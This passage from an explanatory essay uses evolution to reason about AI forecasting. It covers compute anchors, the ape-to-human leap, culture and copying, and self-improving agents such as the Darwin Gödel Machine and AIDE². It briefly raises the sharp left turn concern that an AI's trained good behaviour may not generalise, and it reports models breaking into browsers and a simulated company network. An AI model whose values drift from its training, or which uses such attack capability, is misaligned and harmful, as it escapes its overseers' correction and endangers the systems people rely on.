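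The estimate counts only nematodes, but including larger animals would hardly change it. Cotra put a human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the brains of today's seven or eight billion people together perform slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and for most of the past 600 million years there were no people. Cotra called the nematode the "average ancestor", which is misleading because most of the animals in the total had no human descendants. The total includes all the computation that nervous systems did while humans were evolving, a great deal of which contributed nothing to our evolution.

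Cotra then gave each anchor a weight, her probability that it was the best guide to what training would require with the methods of 2020:

| What training would resemble | Weight |
|---|---|
| One human life up to the age of about 32 | 5% |
| Training a roughly brain-sized neural network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same, on tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| The same, on tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
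| Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| All the nervous systems in evolution | 10% |
| Something more expensive than any of these | 10% |

The evolution anchor therefore had little influence as a best guess but more as an upper limit, because the first six rows add up to a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP, give or take several orders of magnitude, would be enough. Cotra thought someone could reasonably lower this to 75% but did not see how anyone could defend less than 50%.

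One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind that had reached the top level at the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP, and the animals in Cotra's estimate would have performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no cleverer than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. AlphaStar is a good example of how wasteful evolution was, though it had the advantage of starting by imitating recorded games between people.

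### Yudkowsky's objection, and the upper bound

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that AI will reach the human level once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that they use computation just as differently. In his view, predicting AI progress from the brain's computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

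The objection applies most strongly to the evolution anchor. Yudkowsky recalls seeing a similar estimate, of about 10⁴³ operations, around 2006 and dismissing it as ridiculously high. It was the amount of computation needed to build a mind without any idea of how to design one, and he thought researchers were bound to learn something that would reduce that amount. They did, although he says he could not have predicted that the method would be gradient descent.

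Defenders of the anchors reply that an estimate can be far too high and still be useful as an upper bound. If you know you can walk to a town in a week, the trip needs at most a week, even if you later find a bus. In Yudkowsky's essay, which is an imaginary dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character argues that Yudkowsky can't consistently say both that the estimates are predictably too high and that they aren't even upper bounds. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this and says he is making two separate claims, that the biological figures tell us very little about dates and that he also happens to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

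Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt the bound. Cotra's middle anchors assume that a large enough neural network will work, but he suspected that scaling up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop producing improvements at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Today's models are far better than GPT-4, but developers have also added new methods, such as using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, so they never tested his guess about scaling alone.

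The evolution anchor is less open to this doubt, because evolution did produce intelligence at least once. But it is an upper bound only if Earth wasn't very lucky and a simulated world that takes little compute would be enough. Even then, the bound is too loose to be useful for planning.

Yudkowsky also suggests, without much enthusiasm, a better way to use the anchors. As researchers learn more, the computation needed to build AI falls from the amount evolution used to invent brains towards the amount one brain uses. He reckons that gradient descent had already reduced it by about ten orders of magnitude. The direction is predictable, but a forecaster needs to know the rate, which can't be inferred from either extreme.

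### The gap in 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor is larger by a factor of

10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴,

or slightly more than 14 orders of magnitude. The animals in Cotra's estimate would have done as much computation in 50 seconds. With Shulman and Bostrom's range instead, the gap is between 12 and 25 orders of magnitude.

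The true gap may be a little smaller. Companies often keep their figures secret, and Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, a regularly updated chart of the largest runs, notes that estimates for such models are uncertain. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and according to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so by late 2026 the largest runs may have been about ten times bigger than Grok 4's. That would still leave a gap of 13 orders of magnitude. Cheaper chips alone would take more than a century to close it if performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years.

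Models trained with this tiny fraction of evolution's computation can already do a great deal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters are public, broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. The same newsletter gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score so far on Epoch's combined index of AI abilities. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to reach that standard.

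### How much of the gap is due to direction

Gradient descent probably accounts for a large part of the saving in computation. For a model with a trillion parameters, trying small random steps and keeping only the improvements would take about 2.5 million tries to match one gradient step. Each try takes less computation than a gradient step because it doesn't involve calculating corrections, but the total would still be nearly a million times as much, which is six of the 14 orders of magnitude. The comparison is loose, since evolution didn't work by making tiny changes to one enormous network, but it shows how much computation directed variation can save.

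Directed selection saves more, because developers can score a model on the abilities they want without waiting for it to find food, avoid predators and raise young.

The rest of the gap is partly due to leaving out the computation behind the human writing that AI models learn from. By Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, so training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 such lives. Far more than 500 people wrote the text used to train a language model. If there were ten million of them, their brains had performed about 10³¹ FLOP, or 20,000 times as much as the training run. Evolution produced those brains, so a full count of the computation behind the model would also include the entire 10⁴¹ FLOP. Scaruffi makes this objection to comparisons of speed, and it applies equally to comparisons of computation.

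A fairer test would use an AI system that learns nothing from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) came close. It started from the rules of chess and Go, played millions of games against itself, and beat the strongest programs in both. Directed search can therefore work without human examples when the rules are exact and the winner is clear. Nobody has built a comparable simulation of running a company or doing biology, and one might take a lot of computing power to run.

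So the second premise holds in practice. Engineers can produce many of the abilities evolution did with vastly less computation, though they have done so by using what evolution had already made, such as human writing. Because that writing is there for anyone to use, this reliance doesn't change whether there is enough computation to build human-level AI, but it may mean that AI needs more computation to keep improving once it has learned what people know.

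### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Cotra's report put the most likely date for transformative AI at around 2050, and most people who follow the subject now think that too late. In February 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten examined why, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). It relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox of a later model by Tom Davidson, which had built on Cotra's. (The article gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but its argument doesn't depend on this.)

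Cotra badly underestimated *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. This was a bigger problem than the biological quantities. She was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper, but she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and efficiency tripled each year instead. Combined with the growth in hardware, this made the *effective* computation available for training grow 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold. After five years at those rates, the forecast would be too low by a factor of more than 200. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

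Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a single study of programs that label photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match one early program fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work on that goal directly. According to the retrospective, later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

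Changing the anchors, by contrast, would have made little difference. The retrospective reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and that using only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours or days barely changes the date. It also says that Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but that the new kind of AI he expected to overturn the calculation hasn't arrived.

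Evolution was least useful for the part of the forecast about algorithmic progress, because the total computation evolution used is the same whether researchers halve the computation needed for training every three years or every eight months.

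## The step from apes to humans as a model for AI progress

The total computation that evolution used doesn't show how its progress was spread over time. The first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, but the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only six or seven million years ago, about 1% as long ago. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has nearly the same layout. Yet eight billion people now live all over the Earth and some have visited the Moon, while a few hundred thousand chimpanzees live much as their ancestors did. Some researchers infer from this that an AI model designed only slightly better than the one before it might be vastly more powerful.

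Everyone agrees that humans are much more powerful than other apes, but people disagree about what caused the gap and whether AI developers could come across the same cause unexpectedly.

### How little the brain changed

A typical human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's about 400. The ratio of neurons is similar, with about 86 billion in a human brain and an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's. Neither measure is a reliable guide to intelligence. An African elephant, for example, has about 257 billion neurons, though nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement.

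Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that brain size was the smaller part of the change from apes to humans. Selection can alter the size of an organ quickly, so if an ape's brain had only needed to grow, the change should have taken much less time than it did. He concludes that most of the improvement was in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superhuman.

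The brain's energy use is also evidence about how useful the improvements were. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, the brain should have shrunk, leaving more energy for other needs such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

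Yudkowsky also sees no sign that intelligence became steadily harder to improve. *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor that walked upright, took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million years to evolve into us. If each improvement had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

It could have been short because selection for intelligence had become much stronger. His answer uses a standard result from genetics. If a new mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s* in reproduction, and the population has *N* members, then

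chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s*.

In a population of 10,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population and takes about 1,800 generations to do so, or 46,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. If it raises fitness by only 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to 460,000 years. If each improvement to the brain had raised fitness much less than the last, evolution would soon have become very slow.

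This is good evidence that the benefits to reproduction stayed high. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals may still win most contests for food or mates. Yudkowsky accepts this for mates, but he thinks diminishing returns would have let other species catch up, leaving several with something like language. However, several human species did live at the same time until about 40,000 years ago, and ours may have helped to eliminate the others. The fossil record therefore counts against quickly diminishing returns to intelligence, but it doesn't by itself show that a small improvement can cause a leap.

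### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), a colleague of Yudkowsky's, goes further in *A central AI alignment problem* and expects that an AI system will at some point become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without special training in them. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineers, because abilities that had evolved for other purposes were general enough. Soares calls the moment when an AI's abilities start to carry over in this way a *sharp left turn*. It need not involve recursive self-improvement, since people overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

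Soares's main concern is safety. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people then invented contraception, and an AI's training in good behaviour might likewise fail to carry over to new situations. The important evidence on the pace of progress is a set of measurements on which humans abruptly outdid every other species, including airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo carried.

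People with brains like ours had existed for about 300,000 years before any of them flew, in a balloon in 1783. A graph of human airspeed would show no effect of the human brain for nearly all of that time, and then an enormous one. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) similarly argues that the leap from ape to human abilities unfolded gradually from the first humans onwards and sped up in recent centuries, so it owed as much to culture as to biology. Early humans could probably have learned modern mathematics, but there was nobody to teach them.

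On the timescale of evolution, 300,000 years is still very short, about 0.05% of the history of nervous systems. Whether AI could do something comparable in a few months depends on why the change was so fast.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano, whose comparisons of human and natural technologies Cotra used, gave an influential explanation of the step from apes to humans in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). In Christiano's view, chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because selection never favoured those abilities. A chimpanzee gains by finding food and handling rivals. A small change to its brain might have made it much better at building on what others know, but this would not have given it many more offspring, since most of the benefit goes to the group and much of it to later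 generations. Natural selection can't favour a trait because it will be valuable in 100,000 years. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals reproduce, they could improve very quickly.

AI developers select for usefulness all along. If a simple change would make models much more useful, someone will probably find it while models are still weak, and its effects will be modest at first. The history of graphics chips fits this explanation well. AI researchers made a large, sudden gain when they noticed that chips made for video games worked well for neural networks. Once chipmakers were designing for neural networks, another large, overlooked gain became much less likely.

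Christiano forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" path would be fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, whereas at the usual 3% it takes more than twenty years to double. But people would see several years of obvious, dramatic change before the most powerful systems arrived.

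In an online discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether something nearly as good as a powerful AI must have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky argued that it need not, since chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but not 10% of our effect on the environment, and no earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its market value. He also argued that the human case is still evidence even though evolution did not select for technology. Brains shaped by chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations. He inferred that there must be designs in which a small addition brings many abilities at once, whatever the process that finds them is selecting for.

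He is right that such designs exist, but a leap in AI also requires developers to find one late, after everything else it needs is in place. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different if people aim for general ability, and he thought gradient descent had so far followed a more gradual path than human evolution did. But he denied that these differences were enough to make four years of rapid economic growth the natural expectation.

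Ngo is unsure of both parts of Christiano's explanation. He put a 50% probability on the claim that a simple change would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30% on the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on their limitations. An observer before humans existed would probably not have guessed how much chimpanzees stood to gain from culture.

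Developers may also be selecting unintentionally for something other than usefulness. They often train a model on whatever they can measure and hope that other abilities will follow, as when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and found that it could also do simple arithmetic and translate. They are like the Dalmatian breeders, who did not know what else came with the traits they chose. The effect of an overlooked idea may also depend on when someone finds it. An idea that makes better use of computing power will produce a larger jump if it is found after years of growth in computing power. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast change, which seems about right. His objections show that developers can miss things, but many companies are now searching for the same improvements, which was not true of neural networks in the 1970s.

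### Culture and the loss of what animals learn

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes the human leap to the easing of an unusual bottleneck. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Culture allowed humans to pass on some of what they learned as well.

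The possible gain was enormous because brains learn so much faster than species evolve. If a brain adjusts itself just twice a second, then over a 20-year generation it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion

adjustments, while natural selection changes the species' genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Nobody knows how to compare an adjustment to a brain with a generation of natural selection, so the figure is very rough. But if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster.

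AI developers have no similar reserve to release. They don't train a billion small models, delete them all and keep one slight improvement to the training program. They spend most of their computing power on one large model and keep the result. Pope concedes that they usually start each new model from scratch, which wastes the computation that went into earlier ones. But the waste is small, because each leading model takes so much more computation than its predecessors. If each takes five times as much as the last, then all the earlier ones together took

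1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

as much as the newest. Reusing every bit of that work would be like having 25% more computing power, whereas human culture was like having thousands of times more.

This is the strongest reply because it identifies a particular cause and shows that AI training lacks it. But the cause may not have been as simple as Pope describes. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees in West Africa, for example, spend years watching their mothers crack nuts with stones. If passing on even a little more was so valuable, we need to explain why no other species developed this ability further.

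The accuracy of copying may be the reason. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying improves. If each learner picks up a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill will last on average for

1 / (1 − *p*)

people, including its inventor. At 90% accuracy that is 10 people, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. A skill that dies out after ten people will rarely last until someone improves it. A gradual improvement in memory, attention or language could therefore have quite sudden results once inventions lasted long enough for others to build on them.

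Hanson proposed that economic growth speeds up in jumps, but he has long argued that intelligence doesn't improve that way. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks research on human uniqueness shows that language and culture came from several modest improvements, not from a clear difference in the brain's architecture. Evidence of an important difference between human and other primate brains could change his mind. He also thinks that very "lumpy" technical advances, in which much of the progress comes at once, are rare (Hanson 2023, *What are reasonable AI fears*). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as having taken over Hanson's side of the debate. Hanson may well be right about the brain, but the arithmetic of copying shows why several modest improvements can add up to a sudden change in what a species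 can do.

In 2013 Yudkowsky had already considered that culture might be a one-time gain. The more of our success we attribute to sharing knowledge, the less we can attribute to better brains, and the less reason we have to expect a similar gain from a better AI. Yudkowsky replied that people may be only just past the threshold for accumulating knowledge. They share it slowly, by talking and writing, and every child has to start again. An AI system could copy a skill exactly, and with *p* = 1 the formula above gives an infinite chain. He also pointed out that the printing press brought large gains long after people had learned to speak and write. But he admitted that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot.

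Culture also needs a brain that can use it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. After nine months Gua could respond to many spoken phrases but had not learned to say any. A chimpanzee's throat partly explains this, but parrots can pronounce words and haven't developed a language either. So the contributions of brains and culture can't be neatly separated, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

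### Learning that lasts

AI systems have their own bottleneck. A language model may work out something new during a conversation, but this normally doesn't change its parameters, so the discovery is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the whole debate, Byrnes (2025) thinks Pope overlooked this. For knowledge to grow, people have to produce and share ideas, keep the good ones, and build on them. Language models were very good at taking in and passing on ideas, the part that Pope emphasised. The systems available when Byrnes was writing could also judge ideas to some extent, but their judgements didn't accumulate, whereas a person who finds a mistake can stop believing it for good, and the next edition of a textbook can leave it out.

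Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who will come out knowing more mathematics without having been given any new data. AlphaZero improved by itself in a similar way, but it could use the rules of chess to determine with certainty who had won. Software can check formal proofs with the same certainty. When Byrnes was writing, AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself, but AI systems have since settled several famous problems, so that part of the gap closed quickly. Law, military strategy and running a business have no perfect checker, so people have to rely on their sense of whether an idea is coherent.

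Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and suggests a fictional story in its place. A minor goddess called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She gives them brains that can learn, along with drives such as hunger and a dislike of pain, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, humans have ice cream, contraceptives and video games. Ev stands for the programmers, the human genome for their code, and a lifetime of learning for the training of a model.

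The story is a better model than the comparison with apes because the design of the brain stays the same. Everything Ev finds on her return came from people building on earlier ideas. The story also weighs against the suggestion that culture was a one-time gain, since another 100,000 years would presumably surprise her even more. An AI system that could accumulate knowledge as people do might keep improving long after its developers finished designing it. One large difference is that developers can watch their creations, while Ev never checked on hers.

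The story is less useful for predicting speed. Ev's humans spent nearly 90,000 of those years hunting and gathering. An AI system would begin with everything people have written down and could think faster than they do, so it would probably start faster. But it would have fewer easy discoveries left to make. Byrnes expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run and suggests it might take a couple of years. A change that lasted two years should show up in existing measurements of AI.

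### A steady index and sudden successes

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is probably the most useful of these for comparing models over several years. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above this trend. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the gain equalled about four months of progress at the trend rate. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched its score.

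Nothing in this record resembles the gap between apes and humans. Christiano's explanation would lead us to expect this, but Yudkowsky and Soares also expect fairly ordinary progress before a leap, so the record doesn't refute them. A point on the index also has no fixed value in the outside world, so steady growth in points need not mean steady growth in what AI can do.

Progress on a single task can be abrupt. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports results from its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. No defenders responded to the attacks, and a setup error gave the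 models extra access at the start, so a real company's network might be harder to break into. Even so, this is a large improvement for a few months' progress.

Such jumps are common when a task has many steps and one mistake can ruin it. Suppose an attack has 50 steps, and a model completes each with the same probability, whatever happened before. It completes the whole attack with probability *p*⁵⁰:

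| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 50 | Average number of steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 8% | 18 |
| 99% | 61% | 39 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the model becomes only about 11% more likely to complete each step, but nearly 200 times as likely to complete the whole attack. The arithmetic is the same as for copying, with steps in place of learners. Real attackers can often recover from a mistake, which makes the jump less extreme, but they may also find several steps hard for the same reason and then master them together.

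The average success rate over many such tasks can still rise smoothly, because they don't all become possible at once. For example, each of 100 tasks might go from nearly impossible to nearly certain as a model gains five points on the index, with these changes spread evenly over 100 points. At 14 points a year, each change takes about four months. But only about five tasks are changing at any time, so the average success rate rises by a steady 14 percentage points a year.

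The effect on the economy can be smoother still, because people can do the steps that a model can't. Ngo notes that an animal has to manage every part of its life, but an AI system can be valuable without being good at every part of a job. If a model can do 45 of the 50 steps in preparing a company's accounts, an accountant can do the other five. This favours Christiano's view wherever people can help, but Yudkowsky's view fits better where they can't, for instance if a system has to act faster than anyone can follow.

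The human leap differed from these examples because so many abilities depended on one threshold. Once people could preserve and improve what others had learned, they eventually developed farming, medicine and flight. Taking over a simulated network doesn't give a model a similar range of new abilities. Yudkowsky likes to compare such a threshold to the one crossed in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each atom split by a neutron released more neutrons, which could split more atoms. The reaction died away while each neutron led, on average, to less than one more. Yudkowsky recounts that it doubled every two minutes when the average reached 1.0006. An AI system that learned from its own discoveries might cross a similar threshold, as might AI systems that speed up AI research.

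Fermi could calculate roughly how many layers of uranium and graphite the reactor would need because physicists understood what happened to each neutron. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, but a forecaster can often get some warning by measuring progress within a task. In the table, a model that manages 18 steps instead of 9 still fails more than nine times in ten. A forecaster who counted steps would see that the model had become twice as good, even though the number of completed attacks had changed little.

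## When AI systems design their successors

In *Artificial Life* (1991), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that people would create a new class of organisms within fifty to a hundred years, in computers or by genetic engineering. (Farmer later tested cost forecasts with Lafond.) They expected that people would design the first of these organisms, which would later design their own offspring, and that evolution would become extremely rapid.

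Lamarck thought that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have young with longer necks. Farmer and Belin imagined a giraffe that decides longer necks would suit its young and edits their genes. They expected this kind of evolution to be fast because parents could directly pass on what they had acquired and could design improvements instead of guessing. Their evidence was human culture, through which people reached the Moon perhaps fifty thousand years after language appeared.

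But both reasons already apply to machines that people design. Farmer and Belin described cars as evolving when engineers alter the blueprints. An AI system that takes over this work speeds up progress only if it designs better, faster or more cheaply than the engineers did. Farmer and Belin expected an acceleration as large as the one culture had brought, but did not calculate it. They were less sure about software than about hardware, because programs that could write other programs might need breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict.

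### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a *Gödel machine*, an imaginary program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice such proofs are almost never possible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Their software then repeated five steps:

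1. It chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. Every agent in the archive had some chance.
2. The parent examined records of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposed one new feature.
3. The parent wrote that feature into a copy of its own code, which became the child.
4. The child attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the strongest agents attempted another 140.
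5. The software archived every child that ran and could still edit code, even if it had scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were fairly ordinary, such as viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or trying a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt.

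The language models inside the agents kept the same parameters throughout, so only the code around them evolved. The improvements also carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two comparisons. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. This is some evidence of recursive self-improvement, because agents that had improved were better at making further improvements. In the other, they removed the archive and each agent modified the latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive mattered because the best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and keeping only the top scorer would have eliminated that line.

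### AlphaEvolve, AIDE² and other successors

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, a system that improves other programs rather than itself. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program. Google's Gemini models then alter the better programs found so far, and an evaluator scores the results. The user usually supplies the evaluator too (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule work that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. It also made one important routine in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so this is a small case of AI speeding up its own development.

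The company Weco AI went further with AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent. The inner agent gets a fixed budget to improve programs for tasks such as training a model, and AIDE² grades the inner agent on data it has not seen. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade is the highest so far. It kept seven of the 99 rewrites that the outer agent proposed in eight days. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of the research agent that Weco's staff had developed as a product.

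Seven acceptances are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the grades are partly luck. If all 100 agents had been equally good, the second would have had a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on, which gives

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

new records by luck alone. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. In the main run, however, five of the seven came at step 28 or later, when luck would have produced only about 1.3.

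Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used for selection. The final agent beat the original on all of them and matched or beat Weco's product. Some of the largest gains were in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

The original agent kept refining its highest-scoring attempt, so nearly everything it tried descended from one draft. The final agent divided its efforts among five strategies and sent the language model a much shorter history of earlier attempts. Its rule against choosing programs with lucky scores never changed a choice in the later tests. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which other parts mattered. Biologists have a similar problem with genomes, which contain long stretches of DNA with no known use.

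AIDE² was also less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine, because Weco's product did all the rewriting in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an *ignition test*, in which an evolved agent did the rewriting for three runs of 50 steps and the product did it for three similar runs. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the product. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, but the runs varied too much for them to draw a conclusion. AIDE² therefore shows that AI can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

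Using the three meanings of "directed", the systems compare as follows:

| System | Directed variation | Directed selection | Control of reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, by each agent for its own child | Yes, through a benchmark people chose | People wrote the rules for choosing parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, by Gemini models | Yes, usually through the user's evaluator | People wrote the rules for keeping programs |
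| AIDE² | Yes, by the outer agent | Yes, through tasks people chose | People decided that only the best agent so far would be a parent |

Other successors change parts of this arrangement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) briefly describes hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, so AI controls more of the variation. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

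### Why fitness need not rise

Harris has developed a theory for the situation in the table, in which AI systems control the variation and people control the selection. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide to give its descendants. Harris imagines an endlessly branching tree, in which a program may differ completely from its parent and no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. In many biological models, by contrast, mutations are small and a later mutation can undo an earlier one.

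Fitness may not rise even if people always give more computing power to the better programs, because people can choose only among the designs that the programs produce. If every program produces a single successor that is worse than itself, people have no improved design to choose.

A small example shows how fitness can fall and what would prevent it. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2, meaning that each copy leaves two descendants, and each new design is half as fit as its parent. Average fitness will halve every generation. Now suppose one descendant in ten is instead a *locked* copy, which has its parent's fitness and produces only copies of itself.

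If we start with 100 copies of the first program, the next generation has 200 members, of which 20 are locked copies with a fitness of 2 and 180 are new designs with a fitness of 1. The 20 become 40, then 80, then 160, while the new designs get worse and dwindle. The average recovers:

| Generation | Average fitness without locking | Average fitness with 10% locked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
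| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.92 |

Harris proves a general version of this result. If every program has at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a locked copy, and there is a limit to how fit programs can become, average fitness approaches the highest value that the programs' designs can reach. In the example, that value is only 2, the fitness of the first program. Locking only preserves progress, and the theorem doesn't specify how long the population will take to approach that value. If fitness has no limit, failed designs can keep reappearing in large numbers even though a few programs become extremely fit.

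A program's own fitness can also be misleading. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After three generations, the first has three descendants for each original copy and the second has eight. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's descendants its *lineage exponent*. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by their descendants for much the same reason.

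Harris's theory does not allow programs to merge or reuse parts of each other's code, although AI developers do this constantly. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a good idea from a line that is dying out could survive in another.

### How much faster directed search can be

Harris's theory doesn't compare speeds, but Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, do. They imagine a population that faces two kinds of conditions. Suppose that some of a plant's seeds can grow only in wet years and the others only in dry years. A family of plants with only one kind of seed will die out in the first year of the wrong kind. If a fraction *p* of years are wet, a family grows fastest in the long run when the same fraction of its seeds suit wet years. A family in which the fraction is *f* instead grows more slowly, and Lo and Zhao call the difference its *growth regret*:

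regret = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)].

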